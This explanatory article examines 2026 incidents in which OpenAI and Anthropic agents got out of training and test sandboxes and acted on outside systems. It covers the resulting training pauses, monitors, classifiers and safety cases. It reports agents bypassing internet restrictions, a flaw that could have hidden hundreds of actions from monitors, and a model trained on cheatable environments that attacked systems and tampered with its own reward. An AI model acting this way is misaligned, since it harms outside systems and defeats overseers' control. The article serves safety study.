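Language-model agents present a different problem. They work by writing text, some of which their software carries out as commands, such as searching for a document or running a program. In reinforcement training, the model attempts each task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Companies run these attempts in isolated computing environments called sandboxes.

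The tools inside a sandbox are often real software, so skills learned there should transfer well. For the same reason, a sandbox confines mistakes less reliably than a simulator does. A simulated robot's actions affect only the simulation, but an agent that runs commands is operating a real computer, and only the sandbox's settings keep the agent from reaching other computers.

Long tasks make it harder to confine risky practice to simulators and test environments. OpenAI observes in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) that a long-running model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In several incidents in 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic agents acted on outside systems without authorisation during training or testing.

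### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI announced its first response on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It cited a July incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*, the large run restarted on 28 August.

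During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Unlike a shield, this kind of monitoring may stop an agent only after it has acted.

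In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic reported that it had paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the time of the post, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better monitor. Anthropic also built a classifier for its cyber evaluations that detects an attempt to leave the test environment, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is much closer to a shield, although it relies on a learned judgement and comes with no proof.

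Anthropic had to modify the classifier before using it in training. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it, it can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by evading the monitor, and training rewards both equally. A stair gate does not create this problem for a cleaning robot, because the robot cannot learn to hide from it.

OpenAI paused again after an incident in a training run on 20 September. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that the company stopped that run, then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

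OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on 1 October, 11 days after its second pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of its own agents look for ways out of the sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI says it repaired.

Outside reviewers had found other weaknesses. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised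 activity connected with its agents.

### A safety case before training

On 28 September, between the second pause and the restart, OpenAI proposed a more general rule. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and trace them to safety-critical industries.

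The proposal applies safety cases to training, when the system is still changing. An engineer certifying an aircraft can examine the finished machine, but a safety case for a training run has to cover every policy that the model may pass through, including ones that nobody has seen. OpenAI calls safety cases for AI an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

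The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. Among other things, developers should:

- check training tasks, by hand and with agents, so that the model does not earn reward for cheating;
- attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps;
- keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automatic graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning;
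- store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them;
- monitor runs live, with an alarm that can pause a run automatically.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi thinks this may not be enough, but that fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

The September incident shows how a safety case can fail. OpenAI's safety case for the affected run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The company conceded that the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. A shield fails in the same way when its model of the environment is wrong. Writing the assumptions down at least lets the developer see which ones to test, and OpenAI's agents spent part of the pause attacking the assumption about internet access.

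By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as a process of its own, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits, as News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. The proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building models above a given level of capability, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, which common standards would prevent. The proposal leaves open who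 would enforce the limits, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic, meanwhile, delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incident.

### Exploration, faulty setup or misaligned aims

Many of these incidents did not happen during learning, so they cannot all be treated as exploration that went wrong. The Anthropic incidents of July and the one involving Hugging Face took place in evaluations, where developers measure what a model can do. The model may still try one approach after another within a single attempt, but if its policy is fixed, it takes these risks because of what it has already learned.

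The September incident fits the exploration reading better, because it happened in a training run. OpenAI said that the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. On this reading, the algorithm worked as designed, because the model tried something, lost reward and became less likely to repeat it. But the penalty came after the action, as a robot loses points only after its first fall. The same facts also fit a model that had learned to get round obstacles in earlier tasks and did so again despite the penalty. OpenAI abandoned that model, which suggests that the company did not regard the event as a harmless trial, though it may simply have been cautious.

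Another interpretation is that the setup was at fault. Anthropic found that in its July incidents, a misconfigured third-party environment had left internet access open, although the models had been told there was none. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of defence. It now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. It also asks them to write boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. These changes do not settle whether a model will follow such an instruction throughout a long task.

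The setup explains why the models were able to reach outside systems, but it does not fully explain why they went ahead. Anthropic therefore also sees two failures of alignment. One is recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The company had not yet established how much the models had understood, and was investigating by rerunning them with particular features of the environment changed and examining their internal states.

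Anthropic also tested where such aims might come from by training a large model on 80 of its own training environments where cheating could earn reward. It then put this model into simulated versions of several incidents, with another language model imitating the results of every command. The model attacked simulated outside systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

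The simulated staircase had the same kind of flaw, but the consequences here are worse. A robot that exploits a faulty stair learns one bad route, whereas the language model appears to have learned a general willingness to do whatever raises its score. Faulty setup and misaligned aims are therefore partly compatible explanations, because a faulty practice environment can produce misaligned aims. The experiment shows that this can happen, but not that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic deliberately collected the worst environments for the experiment, and describes the link to the incidents as a hypothesis.

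Flawed environments were common. During a month-long freeze in the spring, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its production training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and put them back only after repairs. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added a test with no permitted solution, to see whether a model stops or goes beyond what is allowed.

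What a pause can achieve depends partly on which of these readings is correct. If the setup was the main cause, better containment is enough. Containment also confines exploration, but it does not change the goals a model has learned. Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026) reports that Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, asked whether OpenAI would patch the problem and restart as fast as possible or find the root cause. OpenAI's statements about its 11-day pause mostly concern containment and monitoring. Its September guidelines also cover the rewards that shape a model's goals, but cleaning up thousands of training tasks takes longer than closing a gap in a network.

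Stricter isolation also brings back the gap between simulator and reality, because an agent that practises only with stored web pages and imitation services first encounters live ones after training. Some faults may then appear only in use. The model in OpenAI's July post failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI discovered this only after giving a limited group inside the company access. It withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole trajectories and then restored limited access. Finding such faults with a small group of staff who can stop the model is much safer than finding them on the public internet, but the model was already doing real work when they occurred.
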